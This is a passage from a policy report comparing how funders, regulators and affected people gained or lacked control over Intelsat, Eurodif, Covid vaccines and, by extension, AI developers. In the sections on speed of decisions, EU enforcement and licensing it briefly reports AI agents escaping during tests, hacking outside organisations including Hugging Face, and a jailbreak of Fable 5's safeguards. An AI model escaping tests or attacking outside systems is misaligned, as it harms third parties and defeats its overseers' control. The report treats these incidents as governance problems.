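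As new members joined, everyone's quota shrank, but the treaty limited the newcomers' combined share to 17%. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 83% of 61%, or about 50.6%. (Forethought gives the initial American share as 60.1%, which looks like a slip, because the same calculation would then end just below half.)

The American votes belonged to the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress had created in 1962. COMSAT also managed the system from day to day. Its shares were split equally between telephone and telegraph companies and the public. These shareholders paid for the 61%, and the government put up none of that money. But according to the US Congress's auditing agency, GAO, it was the job of the State Department, the Commerce Department and the communications regulator to instruct COMSAT on how to represent the country.

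The United States got the decision it cared about most, the choice of orbit. AT&T favoured lower orbits, which needed expensive ground stations, but the committee chose satellites that stay above one point on the equator, which suited developing countries and the American military. The first went up in 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every inhabited continent. Forethought reports that most decisions were unanimous, which could mean that the members mostly agreed or that the allies saw no point in opposing a country with 61% of the vote.

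### How Intelsat's members took away the American veto

The allies had accepted these terms in exchange for a promise to renegotiate, and they expected to be stronger by then. The permanent treaty took effect in 1973. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) sets out the new structure, and the accompanying operating agreement, which the Government of Malta has published, contains the formula for each member's investment share:

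Investment share = the member's average daily charges for using the satellites ÷ the average daily charges of all members

Every March, Intelsat recalculated each member's share from its average daily payments for using the system over the previous six months. No member could have less than 0.05%. Suppose a member had paid $3.6 million over 180 days, or $20,000 a day, and all members together had paid $400,000 a day. Its share would be 5%, so if Intelsat needed $60 million for new satellites, it would have to contribute $3 million. If its share fell to 4% the next year and Intelsat's net assets were worth $300 million, members whose shares had grown would pay it $3 million for the lost percentage point. A member that wanted more influence therefore had to use the system more or take over part of the share of a member that wanted a smaller one, and could not just offer more money.

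Votes on the new board of governors depended on the part of the investment share that came from international traffic and some long-distance domestic links. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors split any excess equally. If the United States had been entitled to 52% and there had been 20 other governors, each of those 20 would have gained 0.6 percentage points, so a governor with 1% would have ended up with 1.6%.

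The United States lost its veto through a rule that let a decision pass if all but three governors supported it, whatever their share of the votes. On a board of 21, 18 governors could overrule the United States, so it needed three others to vote with it to block a decision. The 40% limit alone would have left the veto in place, because important decisions normally needed two-thirds of the votes. COMSAT also lost its role as manager after a transition that ended in 1979.

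The board decided what to build, what to charge and which ground stations could connect, but it had little say over what people did with the connection. The treaty guaranteed service without discrimination and the same price to every user for the same type of use, so a member that had invested $50 million paid no less per circuit than a country that had invested nothing. The treaty barred military use of "specialized" services, such as navigation, but not of ordinary telephone and television links.

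Members also had an assembly in which each state had one vote, but it could object to a rival system only by issuing recommendations. A government that wanted its own international satellites had to consult the assembly and wait up to six months for its opinion, but could then go ahead. Many governments wanted their own. Intelsat faced competition from domestic systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001.

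A small treaty body called ITSO survived to monitor the private company's public service commitments. When the satellite operator SES agreed to buy the company, holders of about 73% of the company's common shares committed to vote for the sale, according to ITSO's *Coodinator References* (2026). In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), its director general hoped that SES would agree to fund ITSO for several years at a time, to avoid renegotiating every year. ITSO is in a weak position if it disagrees with the company it monitors, because it has to ask that company for money.

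### An Intelsat for AI?

Forethought thinks Intelsat would be a good model if governments decided to develop AGI together. It recommends starting with a few allies, signing interim terms quickly and using weighted voting, with larger majorities required for important decisions. It takes no position on whether such a project would be desirable.

In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) develops the idea into a plan that he describes as work in progress. The project would have a monopoly on AGI development, in practice or in law, and would be designed to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could decide anything that needed only a simple majority. In the longer version, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he says he isn't confident in all of his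 suggestions.

Intelsat shows that a country far ahead in a technology will sometimes share control of it. The United States gave its allies a role because it needed ground stations and goodwill. Today it depends on TSMC, a Taiwanese company, to make advanced chips, and on ASML, a Dutch company, for the machines that make them. Allies could use that dependence to demand votes over American AI systems.

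The timing may be harder to repeat. In 1964 both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so a promise to renegotiate later was valuable. If the leading AI developer expects its own systems to speed up its research, it may expect its lead to grow. Its partners would then have little reason to trust such a promise, and Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to give up influence later.

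MacAskill's monopoly would also need far stronger rules than Intelsat's. The 1971 treaty referred to a single global system but left any member free to launch a competitor. A reader commenting on *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, a forum version of the report, worried that a project with many member countries could hardly stop the technology from spreading. A member had to build and launch satellites to compete with Intelsat, but a member that stole a finished AI model would need only computers to run it.

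Buying out AI developers would also cost far more than setting up COMSAT did. COMSAT raised about $2 billion in today's money when it first sold shares, and there was no large satellite operator to buy out. Anthropic alone was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, roughly 550 times as much. Governments could start a new project instead, but they would have to hire away existing developers' staff or force those developers to stop.

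A cheaper idea is to spread ownership of existing AI companies among many countries and leave regulation to governments. This could distribute the profits widely, but at companies like Anthropic and SpaceX it would give the new foreign owners almost no control, because the founders have most of the votes.

### Iran and the uranium it never received

Eurodif was a French-based company that enriched uranium, which means raising the proportion of the type that most nuclear power stations need. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran owned it. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* lists Iran among the founders in 1973, but the agreement that brought Iran in appears to date from December 1974.

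The Shah's government lent France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, and in return Iran could buy 10% of the enriched uranium. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment. Its right to a set quantity of a particular product was more specific than the rights most investors in AI developers have.

Iran's indirect stake in Eurodif was only 10%, because it owned 40% of a holding company, Sofidif, which owned 25% of Eurodif. France owned the other 60% of Sofidif. According to an old report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, France also owned 28% of Eurodif directly, Italy owned 25%, and Belgium and Spain owned 11% each.

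If a majority of Sofidif's owners decided how to vote its shares, France controlled about 53% of Eurodif's votes while owning about 43% of the company. If Iran had held its 10% directly, France would have needed a partner to win a vote. Iran's investment therefore helped give France control. Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant* claims that Sofidif gave Iran a blocking minority in Eurodif. That could be true only if Sofidif's rules let Iran veto how Sofidif voted.

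The partners other than France had no access to the enrichment technology either. This kept them from learning how to make material for a bomb, as intended, but according to Arms Control Today it also made it difficult for them to judge decisions such as whether to invest in new equipment. The plant also operated solely under French law, whereas Urenco, the other multinational enrichment company, was based on a treaty between Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

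Iran broke off the arrangement first. After the revolution of 1979, Ayatollah Khomeini's government had no interest in nuclear power, cancelled the contract and stopped paying. Eurodif began production that year. Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, and French companies demanded compensation for the orders Iran had cancelled.

The dispute lasted 12 years. In late 1986 France and Iran agreed that France would repay $330 million and that arbitrators would settle the rest, and Iran's parliament approved the agreement in May 1987, according to *Financial and Banking News* (1987) in the energy newsletter MEES. Meanwhile, French companies tried to seize the repayments as compensation. The law report *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (2021) covers a March 1989 ruling on that attempt.

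The Washington Institute, an American think tank, notes that France decided to repay a week after terrorists murdered Georges Besse, Eurodif's former head, and that the killers acknowledged acting for Iran. But MEES says it had reported on the agreement on 3 November 1986, two weeks before Besse died. The murder therefore cannot have started the negotiations, though it may have added to the pressure on France.

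By 1991 Iran wanted nuclear fuel again. In July its foreign minister came to Paris to sign a settlement and at the last moment asked for enriched uranium, according to French newspapers cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*. He left without signing. France maintained that the supply contract had expired in 1990, and by then Iran was also under Western sanctions.

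They settled at the end of the year. Arms Control Today reports that Iran got back $1.6 billion in total, including interest, and that French firms received compensation, partly from an export insurer. American consumer prices had risen about 2.8-fold since 1974, so the repayment was worth only about 60% of the original loan after inflation. Iran also kept its stake in Sofidif.

The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) later explained that, under the 1991 agreements, Iran's stake gave it no access to the technology and no right to take any uranium. Sofidif's only role was to sit on Eurodif's supervisory board and pass on dividends. By 2007, France had blocked Iran's dividend payments under United Nations sanctions.

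Eurodif never delivered any nuclear fuel to Iran. Iranian officials blame American pressure on France and cite the episode as a reason to enrich uranium at home. They leave out that Iran itself cancelled the contract. If it had not, France would have had to break a valid contract to refuse delivery. France probably could have done so anyway, and Iran would have had to sue for money in a European court without getting the uranium.

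### Moderna's and AstraZeneca's vaccines

The United States paid for much of Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Government scientists helped design it, and in 2020 the government committed about $955 million to its development. That August it also ordered 100 million doses for about $1.5 billion, with an option to buy up to 400 million more.

The government did well on what the contract covered. Moderna made the doses in the United States and had delivered the first 100 million by the end of March 2021. But the government had not set a price for later private sales. After it stopped buying for the whole country in 2023, Moderna's list price was about $130. The vaccine had been updated, was sold in smaller quantities and cost more to distribute, but these differences can hardly explain all of the eightfold increase.

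The American government also had not secured a right to direct Moderna's doses to poorer countries. In 2021 American officials publicly urged the company, which was selling mostly to rich countries, to supply more doses to poorer ones. They could also buy more doses and donate them.

The government also held a patent on a way of stabilising the protein the vaccine uses. Moderna took a licence and paid $400 million, which the government shared with two research institutions. But the worst of the pandemic was over by then, and the licence had no effect on who had been vaccinated first.

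A government can make a price limit a condition of its funding. In 2023 the same health department funded the drug company Regeneron's new antibody treatment on the condition that its American list price would not exceed the price in comparable countries.

The University of Oxford was in a better position than Moderna's funders because it owned its vaccine. Public bodies and charities had paid for nearly all the research behind it. When Oxford licensed the vaccine to AstraZeneca in April 2020, the company agreed to sell it without profit during the pandemic, and permanently to low- and middle-income countries. That December, a Belgian minister accidentally published the prices the European Union had agreed to pay, which were €1.78 a dose for AstraZeneca's vaccine and $18 for Moderna's.

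The weak point was deciding when the pandemic was over. An agreement with a Brazilian manufacturer let AstraZeneca treat it as over in July 2021 unless the company believed in good faith that it was continuing. OpenAI's board once had a similar power to end Microsoft's access to new models by declaring that OpenAI had achieved AGI. AstraZeneca did not use the July date to raise prices, but that November it began signing contracts for a modest profit.

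A low price did not guarantee supply. The European Union had paid AstraZeneca hundreds of millions of euros in advance, but the company had promised only its "best reasonable efforts" to deliver on schedule. In the first quarter of 2021 it delivered about 30 million doses, far fewer than the EU expected. The EU sued in Belgium, and in June the court ordered the company to deliver 50 million more doses by late September. That was much less than the EU had asked for, and both sides claimed victory. They settled soon afterwards.

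COVAX, the international programme that bought vaccines for poorer countries, relied on doses that the Serum Institute of India made under licence from AstraZeneca. Donors had helped finance production, and COVAX had contracts for the doses. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the Indian government stopped most vaccine exports, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. The government held no stake in the vaccine and had not licensed it, but it could block exports because the factory was in Pune.

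### The march-in right

Under the US Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies may own the patents on inventions they make with federal money, but the government keeps a free licence to use those inventions for its own purposes. The agency that provided the money may also "march in", forcing the owner to license the patent to someone else on reasonable terms.

There are four possible grounds. The owner may not have taken effective steps to put the invention to practical use, may not be reasonably satisfying health or safety needs, or may not be meeting a public-use requirement in federal regulations. The fourth ground is a breach of the rule that exclusive licensees must normally manufacture in the United States.

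By the end of 2024 no agency had used its march-in power. The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, had turned down every request, including two over Norvir, an HIV drug whose maker had raised the price about fivefold, and two over Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that cost far more in the United States than in other rich countries. The agency argued that patients could get these drugs and that march-in was not meant for controlling prices. In December 2023 the government proposed letting agencies consider price, but it did not finish the new guidance before the change of administration.

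In August 2025 the Commerce Department threatened to march in on Harvard's patents. The university was in a wide dispute with the Trump administration at the time, over matters that had little to do with its inventions. The threat suggests that an unused right can still provide leverage, including for purposes it was not created for.

Marching in would also have been slow and incomplete for a vaccine. The patent owner can appeal, and on two of the four grounds for marching in, the order has no effect until the appeals are over. A new manufacturer would then be allowed to use the patented invention but would still lack the factory, trained staff and unpatented details of production.

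### When did the money count?

Funders seem to gain control over a technology when their rights are specific and enforceable, and when they can reach the asset even if the other side refuses to cooperate. The disputes above fit this pattern fairly well.

| What the funder wanted | How specific the right was | Whether the funder could reach the asset | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: its choice of satellite | Votes fixed by treaty | Yes, an American company ran the system | It got its choice |
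| Iran: 10% of Eurodif's uranium | Specific, until Iran cancelled the contract | No, the plant was in France | It got none |
| Iran: repayment of its loan | A fixed debt | No | It was repaid by 1991, but lost to inflation |
| United States: 100 million doses from Moderna | Quantity and price in the contract | Yes, the factories were in the United States | It got them |
| United States: a low price after 2023 | No right | – | The price rose to about $130 |
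| Oxford: sales without profit | Specific, except about when the pandemic ended | Yes, until it granted the licence | AstraZeneca largely complied |
| European Union: doses on schedule | "Best reasonable efforts" | Partly | Doses came late, and the EU sued |
| COVAX: doses from India | Specific | No, India controlled exports | Deliveries stopped for months |

Iran's loan does not fit easily with the other cases, because Iran recovered money it could not reach. But a court or an arbitrator can make up for a missed payment with cash, and France had reasons to want better relations with Iran. Neither cash nor better relations could replace uranium or vaccines that a country needed at once. A funder that wants a say over how an asset is used therefore has more reason to worry about where it is than a funder that wants a financial return.

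The march-in right suggests that the holder of a right must also be willing to use it. American agencies could enforce theirs against companies under their own jurisdiction, but did not use it for more than 40 years. They may have feared that companies would stop developing publicly funded inventions.

These few disputes are famous, and cases in which funders quietly got what they wanted attract less attention. They also mix debts, votes and purchases. The pattern is a reasonable guide to drafting a contract, but not to how often funders succeed.

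### What is different about AI

An AI model is a computer file, so its owner can copy it without losing it. Enriched uranium and vaccine doses are used up, but any number of people can keep using a stolen or published model as long as they have computers to run it. A right to stop a release is therefore more valuable to a funder than a right to reverse one, because halting sales after the file is public gives the funder no more control than anyone else has.

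Copying can also help the funder. A developer can give an investor a complete copy of its model, whereas Iran could not have moved a tenth of the Eurodif plant to its own territory. Suppose a government pays for a data centre in exchange for 10% of the computing time on a developer's best model. If the model runs only on the developer's machines abroad, the government is in Iran's position, and the developer or its host country can cut it off. If the government has a copy on its own computers, it can keep using the model after a dispute. The developer will be reluctant to provide a copy, because it could leak or be used in ways the developer forbids.

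Most customers use AI remotely rather than running their own copy, so the developer can change the model, refuse some requests or close an account within minutes. Satellite internet operators have similar control over their service, which has been a problem for Ukraine's army with Starlink. A vaccine manufacturer has much less control, since AstraZeneca could not change a dose after delivery. The funder of an AI developer shares in the developer's control only if the contract says so. The contract also has to let the funder check that it is getting the model it paid for, which is harder than checking that the right number of vaccine doses has arrived.

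The march-in right would give the government little control over AI systems. The leading developers rely mainly on private money, so the right covers few of their inventions. Even if a federal grant had paid for a patented training method, a compulsory licence would let a competitor use the method but would not provide the finished model or the computers needed to train another.

The difference in speed may be the hardest to deal with in a contract. Intelsat recalculated its votes once a year, and its interim committee had 60 days to agree before the voting rule changed. At OpenAI in 2026, employees linked suspicious activity to a test, and less than three weeks later the test's agents broke into Hugging Face. A funder with a vote on a quarterly committee would have heard about it afterwards. To have any say over a decision like that, the funder would need a rule agreed in advance, such as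 an automatic stop when a test system reaches the open internet, and someone inside the developer with the authority to apply it.

A copy also goes out of date. A government that secured the best model available in early 2026 would have had a clearly inferior one by September. If its contract covered "the model" without mentioning successors, it might have had no right to newer versions. Microsoft avoided this problem by getting rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including ones that did not exist when it signed.

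## What say do laws and licences give to people who own nothing?

Most of the people an AI model could harm own no shares in its developer and have no contract with it. Any formal say they have comes from the law, which may let them complain, take part in a hearing or sue, or let a public authority act on their behalf.

How much say the law gives people who own nothing depends largely on when it applies to a product. Some products need an authority's permission before anyone may use them. Companies can sell others without permission but have duties for as long as they sell them, such as monitoring and reporting accidents. The law may also apply only after a product has done harm, when victims can claim compensation or an authority can order it off the market.

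Suppose again that a developer announces on 1 March that it will release a model on 1 April, but this time a public authority thinks the testing is rushed. If the developer needs a licence, the authority can withhold it, and the model stays unreleased while they argue. If the developer has only continuing duties, the release goes ahead unless the authority finds a breach and acts on it within the month. If the law deals only with harm, the authority can't act until someone has been harmed.

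### How reactors and drugs get permission

In the United States, nobody may build or run a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to add two reactors in March 2008 and got their licence in February 2012, over the NRC chairman's dissent. Before they could load fuel, the NRC also had to confirm that they had built each reactor as the licence required. It confirmed this for the first reactor in August 2022.

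Under the rules that applied to Vogtle, anyone whose interests the plant might affect could ask for a hearing, and living within 50 miles was normally enough to qualify. They had 60 days to file and had to raise a specific dispute, supported by facts or expert opinion. A neighbour who showed that the evacuation plan relied on the wrong traffic figures might get a hearing, but simply writing that nuclear power is dangerous would not be enough. This is voice in the sense used earlier, with the advantage that somebody has to answer.

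Local opposition can occasionally defeat a nuclear plant. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, concluded that it could not safely evacuate people living near the new Shoreham plant, and refused to take part in emergency planning. This held up the full licence until 1989. By then the owner had spent more than $5 billion and agreed to close the plant, which never went into commercial operation. The residents had no vote in the company, but the licence depended on emergency plans that their county was supposed to help carry out.

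Drug companies need permission even earlier, before they test a new drug on people. A company sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and waits 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. To sell the drug, the company then has to show that it is safe and effective. Patients can speak at public meetings of the FDA's advisory committees, and anyone can petition the agency, but the FDA doesn't have to do what they ask. In 2020, none of the 11 advisers who reviewed the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm voted that the evidence for its effectiveness was good enough, but the FDA approved it the following year.

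People affected by a decision sometimes want less caution. In 1988, AIDS activists demonstrated at the FDA's headquarters to get experimental drugs sooner, and the agency later gave patients earlier access.

Withdrawing a drug is much harder than refusing to approve it. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, failed a large follow-up trial in 2019. FDA staff proposed withdrawing it in 2020, but its maker contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on sale until 2023. If Makena had still been awaiting approval in 2019, the failed trial would probably have kept it off the market.

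### What the European Commission can do

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires this kind of permission for a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The EU's AI Act instead imposes continuing duties. Developers must tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and must assess and reduce its serious risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), these duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

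The Commission acts through its AI Office. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can first demand documents, then test the model, with access to its source code if necessary, and finally ask the developer to change something. Under *Article 93*, as published by the European Commission, the Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also make a developer's promises legally binding and close the case in return.

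A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The published article applies the same maximum to withholding information, though Christoph gives a lower one.) Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If its fourth quarter matches its third, its turnover for the year will be about $50 billion, so the maximum fine in 2027 would be about $1.5 billion, or 11 days' revenue. A developer might be willing to pay that to avoid a long delay. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission can also shut a developer out of the European market, which would hurt it much more.

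The Commission can therefore get a model off the market, but the developer doesn't need its approval to release one. To stop the release on 1 April, the Commission would have to intervene before then, and it prefers to start with a dialogue.

So far the AI Office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

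In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. On 6 November, the AI Office asked them how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that developers had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

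Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that campaigners and researchers were still urging EU leaders in late November to go further and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market. But four months is a short time for a new regulator. Christoph points out that the Commission imposed no fines in the first year of its cases under another new law, on large online platforms, and he thinks those cases still made companies take the law more seriously.

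The AI Act's exemption for research may matter more than the slow start. The agents escaped during tests, and Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers think the exemption leaves the Commission with no power over testing. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could have withdrawn the finished model from the market but could not have stopped the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. American drug law, by contrast, covers trials as well as sales.

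Ordinary people have little part in any of this. Different groups can bring a problem to the Commission's attention in different ways.

| Who | What they can do | Does it cover the duties on general-purpose models? |
|---|---|---|
| Any person or organisation | Complain about an AI system that the AI Office supervises | No |
| A company that builds a product on someone else's model | Complain about the model's developer | Yes |
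| Employees and others with a professional connection to a developer | Report a breach anonymously | Apparently |
| The scientific panel that advises the AI Office | Issue a formal alert about a model | Yes |

Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot that a small start-up built on Claude, and both the start-up and a patient believe that Anthropic has not assessed the model's risks properly. Only the start-up can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to everyone but excludes complaints about the duty to assess a model's risks. The patient could write to a member of the scientific panel and hope that the panel sends the Commission an alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the Commission may investigate after an alert but doesn't have to.

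People have stronger rights when the law bans a particular use. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go straight to court, and fines can reach 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A victim can prove that such an image exists much more easily than a citizen can prove that a developer's risk assessment was careless.

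### American state laws and the White House accord

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish their rules for managing catastrophic risks and follow them, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Members of the public can also report incidents, but only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

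California cannot refuse permission for a release under this law. The law affects releases mainly by holding developers to their own rules. If OpenAI promises not to release a model until it has reduced certain risks, then releases it anyway, the attorney general can now go to court. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its rules in this way when it released a coding model. OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the rules. The group could take its complaint to the attorney general but could not sue for the penalties itself. A developer can also change its rules, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why.

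New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature originally passed a version that banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have come closer to a power to stop a release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and made the law more like California's. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general will enforce the law.

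Illinois has also required developers to undergo audits. This should make it harder for a developer to falsely claim that it follows its own rules, and an audit can take place without anyone complaining first. But audits only provide information, and nobody can use their findings to stop a release unless a law lets them act before the release date. The requirement is too new to judge by its results.

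The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker than any of these laws. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and it covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is not legally binding because Congress did not pass it, no agency adopted it as a regulation, and the companies signed voluntarily without giving anyone a right to enforce it in court. OpenAI's commitments to California's attorney general, by contrast, come with a right to sue.

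The accord might still have some indirect legal effect. If a listed company told investors that it was complying when it wasn't, the investors might be able to sue over the false statement, but winning would not get a model withdrawn.

### When governments took AI systems offline

Authorities have sometimes acted much faster than these laws suggest, usually with powers that legislators created for other purposes. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had exposed some users' chat titles and payment details. The authority also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages.

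OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then listed the changes it wanted, and the service returned on 28 April with clearer information, a way to object to the use of personal data for training, and an age check. A regulator with no stake in OpenAI had changed a popular product within a month. But it could do this only because the problems involved personal data. Data protection law would have given it little power to act on a concern that ChatGPT could help someone make a weapon.

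Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, xAI's model, in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Both countries lifted the block within weeks, after receiving assurances about new safeguards.

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the American government ordered the company to suspend access to that model and a related one, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The order came in a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

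The Commerce Department had ordered a restriction on only some users, but Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers that night, Americans included, to make sure it complied. Presumably it had no quick way to check everyone's nationality. OpenAI had done much the same in Italy, where it blocked ChatGPT in response to an order about data. Fable 5 was available to subscribers again within a month.

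The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic believed the order was about a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop people from using Fable 5 for certain cybersecurity tasks. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies a 2018 export control law as the most likely legal basis. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

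Just Security also reports speculation that the government was singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk in February. Without seeing the order, outsiders cannot tell whether officials had found a serious danger, misjudged a minor one or wanted to pressure a company they disliked.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write that outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything at most AI developers. The Fable 5 order shows that a government can, within hours. But the order does not meet their conditions for control very well. They want an identifiable person to answer for each decision and a record of who challenged it beforehand. Lutnick signed the letter, but Anthropic's customers and the public could not challenge his reasons because they did not know them. People living near the Vogtle plant had far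 more chance to take part than people who used or feared Fable 5.

### Should AI developers need a licence?

Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to take the licence away. The best argument for this is that some mistakes cannot be undone. A regulator can't recall a model once anyone can download it, as it could a car. Compensation may not be enough either. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so if one of its models caused $2 trillion of damage, the victims would be about $900 billion short even if they took the whole company.

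Licensing also puts the burden of proof on the developer. At present, an authority that suspects a model is dangerous has to find the evidence, most of which is held by the company. A developer applying for a licence has to hand that evidence over before it can sell anything.

Suppose a three-month review of a model costs society $4 billion in delayed benefits, and reviewers would catch half of the models that would otherwise each cause $1 trillion of harm. The review is worthwhile if more than one model in 125 is that dangerous. The reviewers' skill matters a lot, because if they would catch only one in ten dangerous models, the threshold rises to one in 25. Nobody knows the true proportion of dangerous models, so people who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about licensing.

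Governments have few of these experts. The unit enforcing the EU's rules had 36 staff when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web, and AP reported that the AI Office was adding 38. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030, and notes that there are even fewer independent experts qualified to test the most advanced models. Supporters of licensing can reply that other kinds of regulation need experts too, and that applicants' fees could pay for them, as drug companies' fees do at the FDA. Fees would help with salaries, but developers competing for the same experts can also offer them shares.

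Another objection is that established companies would turn licensing to their advantage. A licence application that costs $50 million would be a minor expense for a developer with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, but it would use up all the money of a start-up that had raised $50 million. Large developers would also give the regulator most of its technical advice, and many of its staff might hope to work for them later. The head of OpenAI asked for licensing, which is a reason to check who would find a licence hardest to get, though not a reason to reject the idea. A government could exempt small developers by requiring a licence only for systems above a certain level of capability.

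Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that any threshold for licensing models goes out of date. A threshold that covers only the three best models today will cover dozens of ordinary ones in a few years, including those of small companies. Developers also change their models almost weekly, so an agency would have to decide which changes need a new licence. Ball would rather regulate the company, including its internal use of AI and its research practices, than each model.

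Licensing a company once and then inspecting it would also avoid a long wait before each release. The NRC took almost four years to license Vogtle's reactors. After a wait like that, an AI model would be obsolete, and a developer in a country without licensing would have released several better ones. The agency could still require approval for a major change, as the FDA does when a manufacturer significantly changes how it makes a drug. A company licence could also apply to tests like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, which a licence for releases alone would not cover.

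Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that developers publish how long they take to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If a company releases a major model every two months and a proper check takes four, it will always be releasing models that nobody has finished checking, whether or not it needs a licence.

### Private certifiers instead of a government agency

Ball doubts that a central government regulator could adapt fast enough, and proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, do the checking. If a developer chose to join one and met its standards, it would receive a certificate, and the law would protect it from claims for compensation when customers misuse its models. A developer without a certificate could carry on as before and accept the risk of lawsuits. Several bodies would compete, so that they could try different approaches.

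This would probably bring in more expertise than a government agency could hire, but it would take away some claims that injured people might otherwise have. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to steal $200,000 from a pensioner. She could still sue the criminal, if he could be found. She could not claim compensation from the developer for his misuse, even if she might have won that case had the developer not been certified. Under Ball's plan, she gives up a possible claim in exchange for a lower risk of fraud. Whether that exchange is good for her depends on how strict the certifiers are, and she has no part in choosing them.

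Developers choose their certifiers and will be tempted to pick the most lenient. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later failed. Ball expects competition to improve the certifiers and includes safeguards to keep them from competing by lowering their standards. The government could also assign certifiers to developers at random and pay the certifiers from a common fund, which would remove most of the temptation but also most of the competition.

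Illinois's audit duty and the auditing laws that California passed in 2026, like his proposal, include a check by outsiders. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could notice a suspicious test in June rather than read about it in August. But if they think a release on 1 April is too risky, they can't stop it themselves and can only tell the developer, the authorities or the public.

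## Does a government gain a say by investing or by buying?

A government can influence a company without passing a law, by buying its shares or becoming an important customer. Since 2025 the United States has bought stakes in several strategic companies and fought with Anthropic over the terms on which the military could use Claude. Gulf states have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### The Intel stake and the U.S. Steel golden share

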